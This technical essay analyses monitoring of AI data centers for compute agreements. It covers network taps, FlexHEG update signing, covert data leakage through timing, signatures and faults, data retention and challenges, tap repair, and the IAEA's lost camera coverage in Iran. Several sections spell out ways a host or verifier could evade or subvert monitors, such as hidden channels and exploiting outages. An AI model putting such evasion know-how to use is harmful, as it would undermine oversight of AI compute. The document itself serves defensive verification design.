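This is a good argument for putting a tap outside the server, where it can record traffic leaving the server no matter which virtual machine produced it. The tap still misses work that stays inside. It should run only one program, but its network chip or power controller may have its own small processor and software, which an attestation from the main processor would not cover. The parties therefore have to measure every programmable part or choose parts that nobody can reprogram.

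### The FlexHEG update process

Petrie and Aarne's 2025 technical report describes an update process for the guarantee processor in their proposed system, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). Unlike a tap, FlexHEG could stop an AI chip from working.

Petrie and Aarne's process uses threshold signing. The processor hashes the new program and checks the accompanying signatures against the signers' public keys, skipping any signer who is not on its list or whom it has already counted. It accepts the program once it has counted k valid signatures. The published procedure does not check the version number, but Petrie and Aarne separately include rollback protection among the features the hardware should have.

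The value of k can vary with the type of update. Replacing the whole system might require a large majority of the signers, while changing one number within an agreed range might require fewer. An update can also change the list of signers or k itself. This lets the parties add a signer or replace a stolen key, but it also makes some updates especially dangerous. If one side overlooked a line that lowered k from 2 to 1, the other could approve every later update alone.

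A signed update still has to be installed on the devices. In the simplest arrangement, the parties publish it and operators install it when they like. Petrie and Aarne think this is enough if the device only provides evidence, because its attestations show which version it runs. A tap is such a device, but someone may have to visit it to install the update, which gives that person physical access.

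If the device has to enforce new rules, operators could avoid them by never updating. Petrie and Aarne suggest licenses that expire. Each license specifies the oldest acceptable version, and the processor blocks the AI chip if its software is older or if it has run too long without a new license. With three-month licenses, an operator could put off an update for up to three months. Shorter licenses would reduce the delay but mean more work for operators. The licenses could arrive without an internet connection, over a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. The processor needs a reliable way to measure time. If it counts the chip's working cycles instead of using a clock, an operator could leave the chip idle and save its permitted use for later.

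### When one side refuses to sign

If an update needs signatures from both the verifier and the host, either can block it, even if it is an urgent security fix. The signatures can't provide their protection without also creating this veto. Suppose the two sides hold all the keys between them and an update needs k signatures. However many keys there are, the verifier can't install a program alone exactly when it holds fewer than k of them, and in those same cases the host can block the verifier's updates by refusing to sign.

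Suppose the verifier discovers that a certain traffic pattern makes the taps stop recording. To get the host's signature on a fix, the verifier has to show the host the fix, which reveals the flaw. The host can then exploit the flaw for as long as it can prolong the review. At the speed in Gloria Z's example, its 8,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about 35 hours. Similarly, if the host discovers a leak, it has to show the verifier how to steal its data in order to get the fix signed.

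The Huawei center normally told Huawei about a flaw at the same time as British officials and operators, but it could delay giving Huawei the details if the flaw was important to national security, and it did so in 2019. A verifier that needs the host's signature can't withhold the details from the host.

A party that refuses to sign may also have a good reason. In 2019 Huawei corrected serious flaws in its broadband equipment on schedule, but the correction included a new command that switched off other protections. A host that asks for another week to review an urgent fix might prevent such a mistake, but the verifier would find it hard to tell whether the host was being careful or stalling.

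One remedy is to have every approval expire after, say, 90 days, so that neither side can keep a flawed version in use forever. But either side can then stop the monitoring taps by refusing to renew. If only the tap stops, the host gets an unmonitored server. If the server has to stop too, the verifier can shut down the data center by withholding its signature. Aarne and Petrie also consider extending the lifetime of an update when the approvers disagree, which would avoid a shutdown but leave the flawed version running for longer.

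The parties could instead sign a fallback program in advance, which the taps would switch to during a dispute. It might only count how much data passes and hash nothing. Such a short program would probably have few flaws and reveal little about the host's work. The verifier would also learn much less from it, so a host that preferred it would have a reason to start disputes. Petrie and Aarne consider it a major downside of fallback versions that nobody can repair a flaw in one without the users' cooperation. The taps would also have to exempt the fallback program from rollback protection, so it would always be available to an attacker.

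A third key, held by a neutral country or an inspectorate, would end the deadlock. If the taps accept any two of three signatures, a fix can go ahead despite one refusal. But the third party and the verifier could then together install a program that the host has never seen, and the host would struggle to confirm that they hadn't already signed one. Petrie and Aarne explain that anyone can prove a party signed an update by showing the signature, but proving that it did not sign one would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key. The parties could limit the danger by making the taps wait three days before installing an update that lacks one side's signature, and by letting the third key approve only narrow corrections. The host could object during the wait, but it could also use that time to exploit the flaw that the update is meant to fix.

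The verifier can also stop relying on the taps until the two sides agree on a fix. It would announce that a flaw exists without describing it, and disregard the taps' records from the day the flaw first appeared. Inspectors, power measurements and re-run computations would have to cover that period. If the host found a flaw, it could openly disconnect the taps on the same terms. This gives both sides a reason to agree on a fix, since the verifier loses evidence and the host faces more inspections. But the verifier might invent flaws to get more inspectors into the building, and the host might do forbidden work while the taps are out of use. The agreement would have to specify in advance the substitute checks and a deadline after which some of the servers must stop.

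Suspension is probably the best starting point for taps, because the verifier can stop relying on a tap's records without anyone's signature, and neither side has to run software it hasn't approved. Suspension would do less for a FlexHEG device meant to restrict an AI chip. If a flaw lets the host escape the restriction, the chip will keep doing forbidden work even after the verifier stops trusting the device's reports.

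## Limits on what the monitor sends and keeps

The host can't be sure what each tap contains. Taking apart 50 of 1,000 taps would probably miss a single one that the verifier had altered to copy model weights, and approved software gives no protection if the hardware running it isn't genuine. The host can still protect itself by controlling what leaves each tap, because a stolen model is useless to the verifier while it stays inside. The host also has to limit what a tap stores, because somebody will eventually carry the tap out of the building.

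### Quantity, content, timing and direction

A limit on quantity caps the number of bytes a tap may send in a day. A limit on content specifies what those bytes may be, and a limit on timing specifies when the tap may send them. A limit on direction specifies whether data may travel out of the tap, into it or both.

The host needs all four. A tap that sends one 32-byte message a second stays within its quota even if the 32 bytes are a stolen password. A tap that sends only correct hashes can still leak a secret by sending some of them slightly late. A tap whose outgoing messages follow every rule could still shut down its server if the verifier can send the tap a command.

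The simplest measure is to build the tap without a radio, so its messages must leave by a cable the host can watch. The host can also put the tap in a metal box that blocks signals from a hidden transmitter.

The parties can make an optical fiber link one-way by giving the sender a laser but no light detector, and the receiver a detector but no laser. If the taps can only send, the verifier can't order all of them to fail at the same moment. Baker and colleagues argue for keeping monitors off the internet partly because a verifier that could message many devices at once could use them for sabotage.

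One-way links also have drawbacks. A tap can't receive confirmation that its message arrived, and the verifier can't ask it to resend a lost one. The verifier also can't send the tap the fresh random numbers needed for attestation. Inspectors could bring these numbers when they visit, or the parties could add a second one-way link into the tap that accepts only a number of fixed length. For the stations that would monitor a worldwide ban on nuclear tests, Draelos's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* recommended authenticating the commands sent to a station as well as the data coming from it.

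A fixed message format controls what a tap can send. Every message could be the same length and contain only the tap's number, a message number, a hash and a signature, in that order. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, uses similar rules for its arms-control sensors. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) explains that each sensor signs its data at the source and numbers every message, so a missing message leaves a gap in the count.

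The format should leave out anything the host can't check. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would omit even the time of each measurement, because its last digits could hide information. Instead, the verifier and the host each record the time when a message arrives. Similarly, if the tap reports a temperature to a thousandth of a degree, nobody can verify the last three digits, which could hide about 10 bits.

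Messages wait in a buffer and leave on a fixed schedule so that a tap can't leak data through their timing. Without the buffer, a tap that could send one message at any millisecond of each second would have 1,000 moments to choose from, enough to encode about 10 bits per message. It could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 26 messages, or less than half a minute. The host has to run the buffer, since a dishonest tap would ignore the schedule. The verifier can check the tap's signatures to confirm that the buffer hasn't changed the messages.

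Finally, the host gets a copy of every message, which an optical splitter can provide by dividing the light in the fiber. Without a copy, the host would have to trust that the tap was following the rules.

### What a cap on quantity protects

Suppose each tap may send one 32-byte hash a second. That comes to 32 × 86,400 bytes, or about 2.76 MB, a day. An altered tap that sent pieces of a model instead of hashes would need about 990 years to send a 1 TB model. But all the taps share one design, and 1,000 altered taps could each send a different part and finish in about a year.

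| Secret | Size | One tap | 1,000 taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 TB | 990 years | 1 year |
| The same model, compressed | 250 GB | 248 years | 90 days |
| Source code | 1 GB | 1 year | 9 hours |
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | One message | One message |

The compressed model stores each number in a quarter of the original space. Developers often compress models this way to run them more cheaply, so a thief would lose little by taking the compressed version.

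The cap therefore has to cover the whole site, not just each tap, and include the monitors that aren't taps. One camera sending video at 1 megabit a second transmits 10.8 GB a day, about four times as much as all 1,000 taps together.

The parties could greatly lower the cap by having each tap collect the day's 86,400 hashes in a list, hash the list and send the verifier only that result. The host would keep the list, and the verifier could later check it against the result. A thousand taps would then send 32 KB a day and need more than 85,000 years to leak the model, but they could still leak an encryption key in a single message. If the verifier's hackers had already stolen an encrypted copy of the model, that key would let them decrypt it.

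So a cap can protect a model, because a model is large, but no workable cap can protect a key, a password or the answer to a yes-or-no question. To protect those, the host has to control the content of each message. Baker and colleagues point out that when a computer analyzes a host's data, the host often knows which tests the verifier will run, so it can predict part of the output and check the content as well as the length.

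### Simmons and the seismic stations

Nuclear test monitoring raised the same problem decades earlier. Sandia worked on unattended seismic stations that a verifier could place on a host's territory to detect underground explosions. A host that had secretly tested a bomb would want to replace the station's recording with one that showed no explosion, so the verifier needed messages that the host couldn't forge. Ordinary encryption would have prevented forgery, but no host would let a rival's equipment send out data that the host couldn't read.

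Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, worked on a way to satisfy both sides, which he explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985). The station can encrypt its messages with one key while the host holds a different key that only decrypts. The host can then read every message but can't produce one. In Simmons's example, the station adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit measurement and encrypts the two together. An encrypted message that the host made up at random would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something ending in 16 zeros. Adding more zeros would make forgery harder.

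Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt messages. The host can't have the key beforehand because it could use it to forge messages, so the verifier has to hand over the key after each message is sent. Until then, the host has to trust the station. If a message contains a stolen secret, the host finds out only after the secret has left the country.

Simmons also found a weakness in the two-key arrangement. If the station can encrypt the same measurement in two ways, and both versions decrypt to what the host expects, the station can send the verifier one hidden bit by choosing between them, and the host will find nothing wrong. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. Digital signatures have the same weakness when a message can have more than one valid signature, and in some signature schemes the hidden data can be as long as the message. The host can't learn why the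 station chose one signature over the others by checking that it is valid.

Even a few hidden bits can matter. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes an American plan from 1978 to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos they were in. The Soviet Union would have needed signed messages that the United States couldn't forge. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000, so ten bits hidden in a signature could have revealed where a missile was.

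By 1988 Sandia had a scheme that joined two or more authentication channels, each from a different party. According to *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, each party has to trust only the part it contributed, everybody can read all the data, and an undetectable forgery would require all the parties to collude. The paper presents the scheme as a complete technical solution to a limited problem. The scheme assumes that a working data-collection system already exists and that cheaters can interfere only with the data. It would not cover a host that muffled the seismometer or ran a cable around a tap.

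Later work kept the principle that everyone should be able to read the data. Johnson (1989), in *Data Transmission Authentication Techniques for Use in Unattended Surveillance Systems*, describes video and digital systems that send authenticated data "in the clear" (unencrypted) so that anyone can verify the data. For a test ban with many members, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommends public-key authentication, which lets every member check the data.

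The parties could choose a signature scheme for the taps in which each message has exactly one valid signature. An altered tap then couldn't hide information by choosing among valid signatures.

### When the host can recompute every hash

A host with its own copy of the traffic can compute the hashes itself and compare them with the tap's messages, as Cankaya proposes. A tap that sends 2.76 MB a day then no longer has 2.76 MB of room for stolen data, because the traffic determines every byte of every hash. If the tap sends a key in place of a hash, the host will find a mismatch.

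The host has to check every message, since a host that checked one in a hundred would miss a single stolen key 99 percent of the time. It also has to check each message before it leaves, because finding the theft afterward doesn't undo it. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe warhead monitoring equipment that signs its data and sends them to the host, which reviews them and then forwards them to the monitoring party. The host can't alter signed data undetected, but it can delay them, so an agreement on taps would need a deadline after which a message counts as missing.

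Recomputing works only if the host can predict everything that goes into the messages, and it can't predict the random sampling in the running example. An altered tap that picks one piece of traffic in every hundred could leak more than six bits through each choice, while the host would see only correct hashes of real traffic. But the host must not learn the choices in advance, or it could send forbidden data in the pieces that the tap will skip.

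The verifier could avoid this problem by fixing the choices before installation. It would load each tap with a secret random number for every day and give the host the hashes of those numbers. At the end of each day, the tap would reveal that day's number. The host would check it against the hash and work out which pieces the tap should have picked. Alternatively, the taps could hash all the traffic, so they would have nothing to choose. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the links between a data center and the outside world.

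Correct hashes can also reveal too much when the data behind them are easy to guess. Cankaya and colleagues consider a chatbot that sends its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If the rest of each message is predictable, a verifier could hash all 200,000 possible messages and look up every token of every answer. A verifier with a specialized chip that computed 200 trillion hashes a second could, in a month, recover meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens.

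The usual defense against guessing a message from its hash is to mix in a secret random number before hashing. But if the tap chose that number, it could leak bits by trying numbers until the hash began with them, and the host's comparison would still succeed. Cankaya and colleagues suggest hashing 100 messages together, which makes guessing infeasible even with no random number added.

An altered tap can still communicate by failing. Cankaya notes that a device can leak one bit each time it deliberately causes a fault, and wants the parties to agree on how many faults to allow before an investigation starts. A fault leaks more than one bit if the verifier sees exactly when it happened. A tap that sends a message every second has 86,400 moments a day at which to fail, so the timing of one failure can carry about 16 bits, and 16 such failures could convey a 256-bit key.

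Sending one batch a day would stop taps from leaking information through timing. But 1,000 altered taps that all knew the key could still leak about 10 bits each time one failed, through the choice of which one. At one failure a week, they could leak the whole key in half a year. The host can defend itself by changing its keys more often than that, but this doesn't work for a secret that can't be changed, such as a research idea that fits in a sentence.

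### Who keeps the data

Bounded retention is an agreement on which data to store, who stores them, for how long, and under whose seal. The main choice is between a tap that keeps the raw data it copies and one that sends only hashes while the host keeps the data.

| | The tap keeps raw data | The tap sends hashes and the host keeps the data |
|---|---|---|
| If the host deletes its files | The tap still has the evidence | Only the hashes remain |
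| If somebody steals the tap | The thief gets samples of everything the server sent or received | The thief gets very little |
| Seals on the stored data | Both sides', so that neither opens the storage alone | None, because the hashes reveal any change |
| Storage needed | In every sealed tap | In the host's own storage rooms |

Recordings from the IAEA's cameras in Iran are a precedent for keeping raw data under seal in the host's building, but taps produce too much data for this to be practical. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing all the traffic from a tap would fill a 1 TB drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, depending on where the tap sits. Even a 1 percent sample of a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second comes to 86.4 TB a day. That would fill about three of the 28 TB drives on sale in 2026, so someone would have to keep opening the sealed box to replace them.

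Hashing doesn't remove this burden, because the host still has to store the same samples if it wants to account for them later. It also has to keep whatever it needs to reproduce the data exactly, including the keys if the traffic was encrypted. Networks also add headers to every message, which contain addresses and other delivery information, and operators seldom keep them. If a tap hashes the headers too and the host discards them, nobody can reproduce the hash. To avoid this, either the tap can hash only the contents, or somebody can store the headers, which roughly triples the verifier's storage, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*.

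Published estimates suggest that storage is affordable, at least for traffic with the outside world. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data center with 100,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second for users. They assume that each token travels in its own 200-byte message and gets its own 32-byte hash. A year of this traffic would produce 1,260 petabytes (PB, or thousands of terabytes) of messages and 6.3 quadrillion hashes, which would take up another 200 PB. The drives for the messages would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center. Cankaya and colleagues leave out backups and the machines that run the drives, but their assumptions about the amount of data are deliberately pessimistic. Grouping 100 messages per hash would shrink the hashes to 2 PB, and compressing the messages would save much more.

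Baker and colleagues separately estimated that storing data from a model's users for a month would add on the order of 0.01 percent to the cost of running the model.

Traffic between servers is far larger. If the links of the 1,000 servers ran at full speed all day, a 1 percent sample would come to 86.4 PB a day for the whole site. At that rate, these 8,000 chips would take 15 days to fill the drives that last a year in the estimate for 100,000 chips. Real links are often idle, so the volume would be lower, but the parties would probably still have to sample less or keep the data for a shorter time. With a 0.01 percent sample, a year of data would fit on about 11,000 drives costing €5.6 million. The host could also keep its original code and inputs and regenerate the traffic when asked, if it can reproduce every bit.

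### Challenging the stored data

In a challenge, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the host has to produce the matching data. If the host has misreported a share p of its records and the verifier challenges k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 challenges detect misreporting of 0.1 percent with 96 percent probability. The probability is 63 percent with 1,000 challenges and 99.995 percent with 10,000.

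As with teardowns from a large delivery, the number of checks needed depends on the share the verifier has to find and hardly at all on the total. If that share stays the same, the number of challenges can stay small as data centers grow. But eight AI chips are 0.1 percent of the host's 8,000 and only 0.008 percent of 100,000. If the misreported share of the records is also 0.008 percent, finding it with the same probability takes about 40,000 challenges.

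If the tests recognize only half of the false records, 3,200 challenges find 0.1 percent misreporting with a probability of 80 percent.

A simple tap cuts the traffic into pieces without regard to where one file ends and the next begins, so the verifier may have to challenge a long run of hashes to be sure of getting a complete file. Cankaya suggests that the host could publish labels for the hashes, for instance marking one range as an answer to a user and the next as a file download. The labels would help the verifier choose which hashes to challenge, and it wouldn't have to believe them, since a challenge would expose a false one.

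If the challenged data are missing or don't match their hash, Cankaya would count the challenge as failed. This rule is harsh for a host with 45,000 drives, the number in the €22.5 million estimate. If one drive in a hundred breaks each year, the host loses 450 drives' worth of records, and a verifier that makes thousands of challenges will almost certainly ask for some of them. The verifier can't tell this accidental loss from deliberate destruction of evidence. The parties should therefore require a second copy of everything, which would double the cost of the drives.

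### How long to keep the data

A host has good reasons to delete data quickly. Users' questions can contain medical details or state secrets, and a store of all of them would attract thieves. Some AI companies offer customers a service that keeps none of their data, and Baker and colleagues warn that mandatory storage may conflict with data protection law. They suggest a short retention period, "perhaps days", especially when the checks have found no discrepancies. A window of this length has a precedent. Cankaya notes that until May 2026, US rules required federal civilian agencies at the highest of four logging levels to keep a full record of their network traffic for 72 hours.

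Keeping data for only a short time weakens routine checks very little. Suppose the host does forbidden work with all its chips on one day of the year, and the verifier spreads 3,200 challenges evenly over the year. If the host keeps the data all year, each challenge has a 1 in 365 chance of landing on that day. If the host keeps the data for only ten days, the verifier makes about 88 challenges while the forbidden day's data is still held, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of landing on that day. Either way, about nine challenges land on the forbidden day on average, and the chance that all of them miss it is below 0.02 percent.

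Once the host has deleted the data, the verifier can't go back and check it, which matters much more when a suspicion comes late. A whistleblower may report a secret training run six months afterward, or somebody may discover a flaw that made last year's tests too lenient. Cankaya wants old records to remain available for this reason. A host that knows the verifier will reexamine them with better software has to fool tests that don't exist yet.

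The hashes are still worth keeping. If the whistleblower has saved a copy of an incriminating file, the verifier can hash it the way the tap would have. A match would show that the file passed through a particular server on a particular day. But the verifier would need to know exactly how the tap divided the traffic, and a single changed character would prevent a match.

The parties could agree to keep most data for a short time and a small sample for longer. If the sample were every record whose hash begins with two zeros, a host could make tiny changes to an incriminating record until its hash began with something else, then delete the record without breaking the rules. Baker and colleagues describe this attack and suggest that the verifier instead pick from the hashes without seeing the data. Small changes won't help the host if the verifier picks only after the host can no longer change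 the records.

The agreement could also let the verifier freeze deletion when it has a specific suspicion. A freeze only works if the data hasn't been deleted yet, so it would help with an anomaly the verifier notices within days, but not with the whistleblower. Freezes would also need a limit, because a verifier that froze everything would turn the ten-day window into a permanent archive at the host's expense.

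### Proving that data are gone

The host will want proof of erasure before a tap leaves the building, and the verifier will want it if an agreement requires the host to delete a dangerous model.

Cankaya describes a way to check that a device has erased its old data. The verifier fills the device's memory with random data, which can't be compressed, and then asks for the contents of randomly chosen positions. A device that kept old data has no room for all the new data, so some of its answers will be wrong. By the challenge formula, 300 questions have a 95 percent chance of exposing a device that held back 1 percent of its memory. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of AI servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their built-in drives would take hours.

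A device could cheat on the test by storing the random data elsewhere and fetching them when asked. The verifier can guard against this by disconnecting the device from the network or timing its answers. A server reads its own memory in roughly 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. However, nobody had yet shown that a probe on the network could reliably distinguish the two.

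The test also depends on knowing the true size of the memory. Drives contain spare capacity that users can't normally reach, and a chip could have enough hidden memory to hold a 32-byte key. Like caps on communication, the method works much better for a model than for a key.

Even a perfect erasure test shows only that one device no longer holds the data. Somebody could have copied the data earlier, and copying leaves no mark on the original. If a host wipes every server in front of inspectors, the forbidden model may still be on a drive in another city. Erasing a tap is more convincing, because the host has watched everything the tap ever sent. If no copy could have left through the cable and nobody has removed any parts, wiping the tap destroys the only copy it could have made.

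The host might prefer to shred an old tap, since a tap costs very little compared with a model. But shredding would also destroy any sign that the host had tampered with the tap, so the verifier would want to examine it first.

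## Supervised maintenance and repair

Taps eventually break and have to be replaced at the rack. In supervised maintenance, technicians from one side replace the tap while the other side watches, and both then sign a record that the tap in that position matches the approved design again. This differs from an inspection, which leaves the tap unchanged, and from an update, which changes only its program.

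A repair undoes several protections at once. It requires breaking a seal and replacing a part, and for a while nothing records the server's traffic. The verifier must worry that the host will install a look-alike part or use the gap in recording for forbidden work. The host must worry that a rival's inspectors now have a good reason to bring new electronics close to its servers. Either side can also force a repair by making a tap fail.

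### One repair, step by step

If tap 417 stops sending its once-per-second hash, both sides notice almost immediately because both receive copies of the messages, and the last good message marks the start of the gap. A tap that keeps sending but samples too little is worse, because the fault may go unnoticed until the next test. The gap then reaches back to the last test the tap passed, perhaps months earlier.

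The agreement gives the verifier a response time, say three days, to get inspectors to the site. The host's escorts check what the inspectors are carrying and take them to the rack by an agreed route. Before anyone touches the tap, both sides compare its seals with the installation record. If a seal is already broken, the visit becomes an investigation.

The parties then cut the seals and replace the whole tap. Repairing it on the spot would be cheaper, but they would have to open the case in the data center, where neither side can examine a loose chip properly. They draw the spare at random from a store in the same building. Both sides have sealed the store, which they stocked from the deliveries they had already sampled.

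Nuclear inspections provide a precedent for monitoring spares. The IAEA used to monitor Iran's stored centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and could see when Iran removed one to replace a broken machine. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), Iran withdrew 97 centrifuges in about three months for use at its main enrichment plant.

As with any discarded tap, the host will want the broken tap's data destroyed, and the verifier will want to examine the tap first, here to learn why it failed. The parties can lock it in a container under both sides' seals, keep it in the building, examine it together later, and then destroy its memory with both present. They should remove its public key from the list of accepted keys the same day, in case the host extracts the private key.

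The new tap goes through the same random-data test used at installation. Both sides seal it and record its serial number, key and seal numbers. They also write an account of the gap, giving its start and end, the cause if they agree on one, what the host says the server was doing, and what other monitors recorded during it.

### What an escort can see

Each side escorts the other: the host's staff watch the inspectors, who in turn watch the host's technicians. An attentive escort can see who touched the tap, which tools they used, whether the spare's serial number matches the list, and whether anyone wandered off. Video from two angles helps when someone blocks the view.

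An escort can't see inside a chip or tell what a laptop is sending through a diagnostic cable. The parties can ban laptops and phones from the visit and have the inspectors use tools that stay in the building. Keeping inspectors from remembering what they see is harder. An inspector who walks through the hall learns roughly how many racks there are and how the host cools them, so the host will want to cover whatever the agreement doesn't entitle the inspectors to see.

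Everyone at the rack is watching the repair of tap 417, so the escorts won't notice if a technician moves a cable at the other end of the hall during that hour. Supervising the repair provides no evidence about the other 999 taps.

### Eighteen failures a year

Engineers describe reliability by the mean time between failures. Suppose it is 500,000 hours, or 57 years, for these taps. This means that a large group of taps in their normal working life averages one failure per 500,000 hours of combined operation, not that each tap lasts 57 years. A thousand taps run for a combined 8.76 million hours a year, so the host should expect about 18 failures a year (8,760,000 / 500,000).

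The unmonitored time depends on how quickly the parties replace a tap. The table assumes eight AI chips per server and 10^15 operations a second per chip, the speed used earlier.

| Time to replace a tap | Unmonitored server-hours a year | Unmonitored chip-hours a year | Most operations possible in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 420 | 3,400 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 3 days | 1,260 | 10,100 | 3.6 × 10^22 |
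| 45 days | 18,900 | 151,000 | 5.4 × 10^23 |

With a three-day response, the gaps come to 0.014 percent of all server-hours. Even if the host moved one secret job from broken tap to broken tap all year, it would reach only about 4 percent of the strict 10^24 threshold. If broken taps waited for a quarterly inspection, which roughly corresponds to the 45-day row, the host could pass half of that threshold. Fast repairs therefore matter much more than slightly better taps.

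The host could also switch off any server whose tap fails until the tap is repaired. If each repair took three days, the host would lose the same 0.014 percent of its capacity, which seems small, but it would need spare servers with working taps so that one failure didn't hold up a large training run. A camera or power meter would have to confirm that the server stayed off until the inspectors arrived.

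Staffing is harder on a national scale. Nvidia's 2023 shipments would need about half a million taps, which would fail at a rate of one an hour.

### Honest faults and induced ones

A host can break a tap with heat or a power surge, and a verifier can build one to fail when it wants a reason to visit. Counting failures reveals such cheating only when it adds many failures. If genuine failures average 18 a year and occur independently, 30 or more would occur by chance in only about 0.4 percent of years. But 23 or more would occur in about one year in eight, so a host could cause five extra failures without attracting much attention.

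Simultaneous outages are stronger evidence of tampering than single ones, because a host that wants several servers to work together unseen needs their taps to be down at the same time. If repairs take three days, two taps will be down together by chance two or three times a year, three about once in six years, and four about once in 130 years. Even a rare simultaneous outage isn't proof of tampering, because a failed cooling unit or a bad batch of parts can also disable many taps at once.

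The parties could keep identical taps running in a neutral laboratory for comparison, but 100 of them would fail fewer than twice a year, which is too few for a useful comparison. Pooling the failures from many data centers would give a better baseline. Taking the dead tap apart may reveal burn marks from a power surge, but neither side could determine from them whether the surge was deliberate or accidental.

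### The IAEA's cameras in Iran

The IAEA has published a detailed record of what happens when a host interrupts the servicing of monitors. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited its nuclear program and accepted extra cameras and instruments. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to drop its commitments a year later. In February 2021, under a new Iranian law, Iran ended the extra monitoring.

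Two days before that took effect, Iran and the IAEA reached a temporary understanding for up to three months. The cameras would keep recording, but the recordings would stay in Iran, where the IAEA could not view them. If Iran returned to the 2015 agreement, the IAEA would get the recordings and could fill in the missing period. In May the two sides extended the arrangement by a month. When that month ran out, Iran had not answered the IAEA's letter about a further extension, according to the IAEA's report of June 25, 2021. After that, the IAEA had only informal indications that its cameras were still running.

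On June 23, the day before the extension expired, an apparent sabotage attack hit a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran removed the four IAEA cameras there and didn't show them to inspectors until September 4. According to the IAEA's report of September 7, 2021, one was destroyed, another was badly damaged, and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed the media without examining it. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing.

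The IAEA and Iran never agreed on what had happened to the records. The Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* reported that IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi called their disappearance "very strange", while Iran's atomic energy organization insisted that sabotage had destroyed them.

Meanwhile, the other cameras had been overdue for servicing since around August 24. The IAEA's standard practice is to service equipment at least every three months if it doesn't regularly send data to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. On September 12, Iran agreed that inspectors could service "the identified equipment" and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under both sides' seals. The inspectors did this on September 20–22 everywhere except Karaj, where Iran turned them away on September 26, according to the IAEA's report of that day.

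Iran then maintained that the agreement had never covered Karaj, and the IAEA replied that it excluded no location. Iran also said it was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras, and asked the IAEA to waive the cameras' legal immunity so that it could examine them. The IAEA's report of November 17, 2021 describes the dispute. Grossi rejected the suspicion that the cameras had been used in the attack because the IAEA checks its cameras on delivery and keeps track of them afterward. This was good evidence for the IAEA, but Iran could not verify it. Grossi did offer to let Iranian officials inspect the cameras with IAEA inspectors present.

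In December 2021 the IAEA and Iran agreed that Iran's security and judicial officials would analyze a sample camera and its technical documents in front of inspectors, according to the IAEA's report of December 15. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) reports that the officials did so on December 19 and that the IAEA had put new cameras in the workshop by the end of the month. The examination could show Iran how that model of camera worked, but not that the four cameras from Karaj had matched the sample, which the IAEA had supplied. The workshop had been without cameras for about six months, and the IAEA could not be certain that Iran had made no parts there during that time.

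The arrangement lasted until June 2022. On June 8, Iran told the IAEA that the extra equipment would be removed, and within three days inspectors had taken out 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor and a flow meter. They stored everything in Iran under IAEA seals. The IAEA reported on June 9 that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the recordings if they stayed under seal and the equipment was reinstalled within three to four weeks.

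The equipment was still not back in place by September, more than 12 weeks later. In its report of September 7, 2022, the IAEA considered the best case, in which Iran hands over all its records, accepts extra inspections, and the recordings prove complete and accurate. Even then, it expected "considerable challenges" in confirming how many centrifuges and how much heavy water Iran had.

Three years later, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) stated that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge for that period about Iran's production and stocks of heavy water, uranium ore concentrate, centrifuges and two main centrifuge components, and that this "will not be possible to restore".

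By then the IAEA had lost much more of its ability to monitor Iran's nuclear program. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran suspended cooperation. The two sides agreed on new procedures in September, but Iran declared them void in November. After further attacks in February 2026, the IAEA inspected only the Bushehr power plant, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It could give no information on how many centrifuges Iran had or where its enriched uranium was.

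Reuters reported on November 13, 2026, that IAEA inspectors had still not returned to any of the Iranian sites bombed in 2025 (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

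### Later access does not restore a lost period

The IAEA described its loss of knowledge about enriched uranium differently from its loss of knowledge about centrifuges. It said the uranium loss "urgently needs to be addressed", presumably because inspectors who regain access can weigh and measure whatever uranium they find. They can also count centrifuges, but they can't tell whether the count is complete because they don't know how many Iran built while nobody was watching.

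A repaired tap leaves the same kind of gap in the record. It produces good hashes once it restarts, but no independent hashes exist for the traffic sent while it was offline, so the host could write a plausible record of that traffic afterward. Re-running the declared work can show that the host did that work, but not that the server did nothing else.

The best reply is that the verifier should still have other evidence when one monitor breaks. When server 417 exchanges traffic with another server, the other server's tap still samples it, so only traffic to places without a working tap goes unsampled. Power meters also keep running. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent kinds of evidence, including national intelligence and staff interviews, so that if one fails, the others remain.

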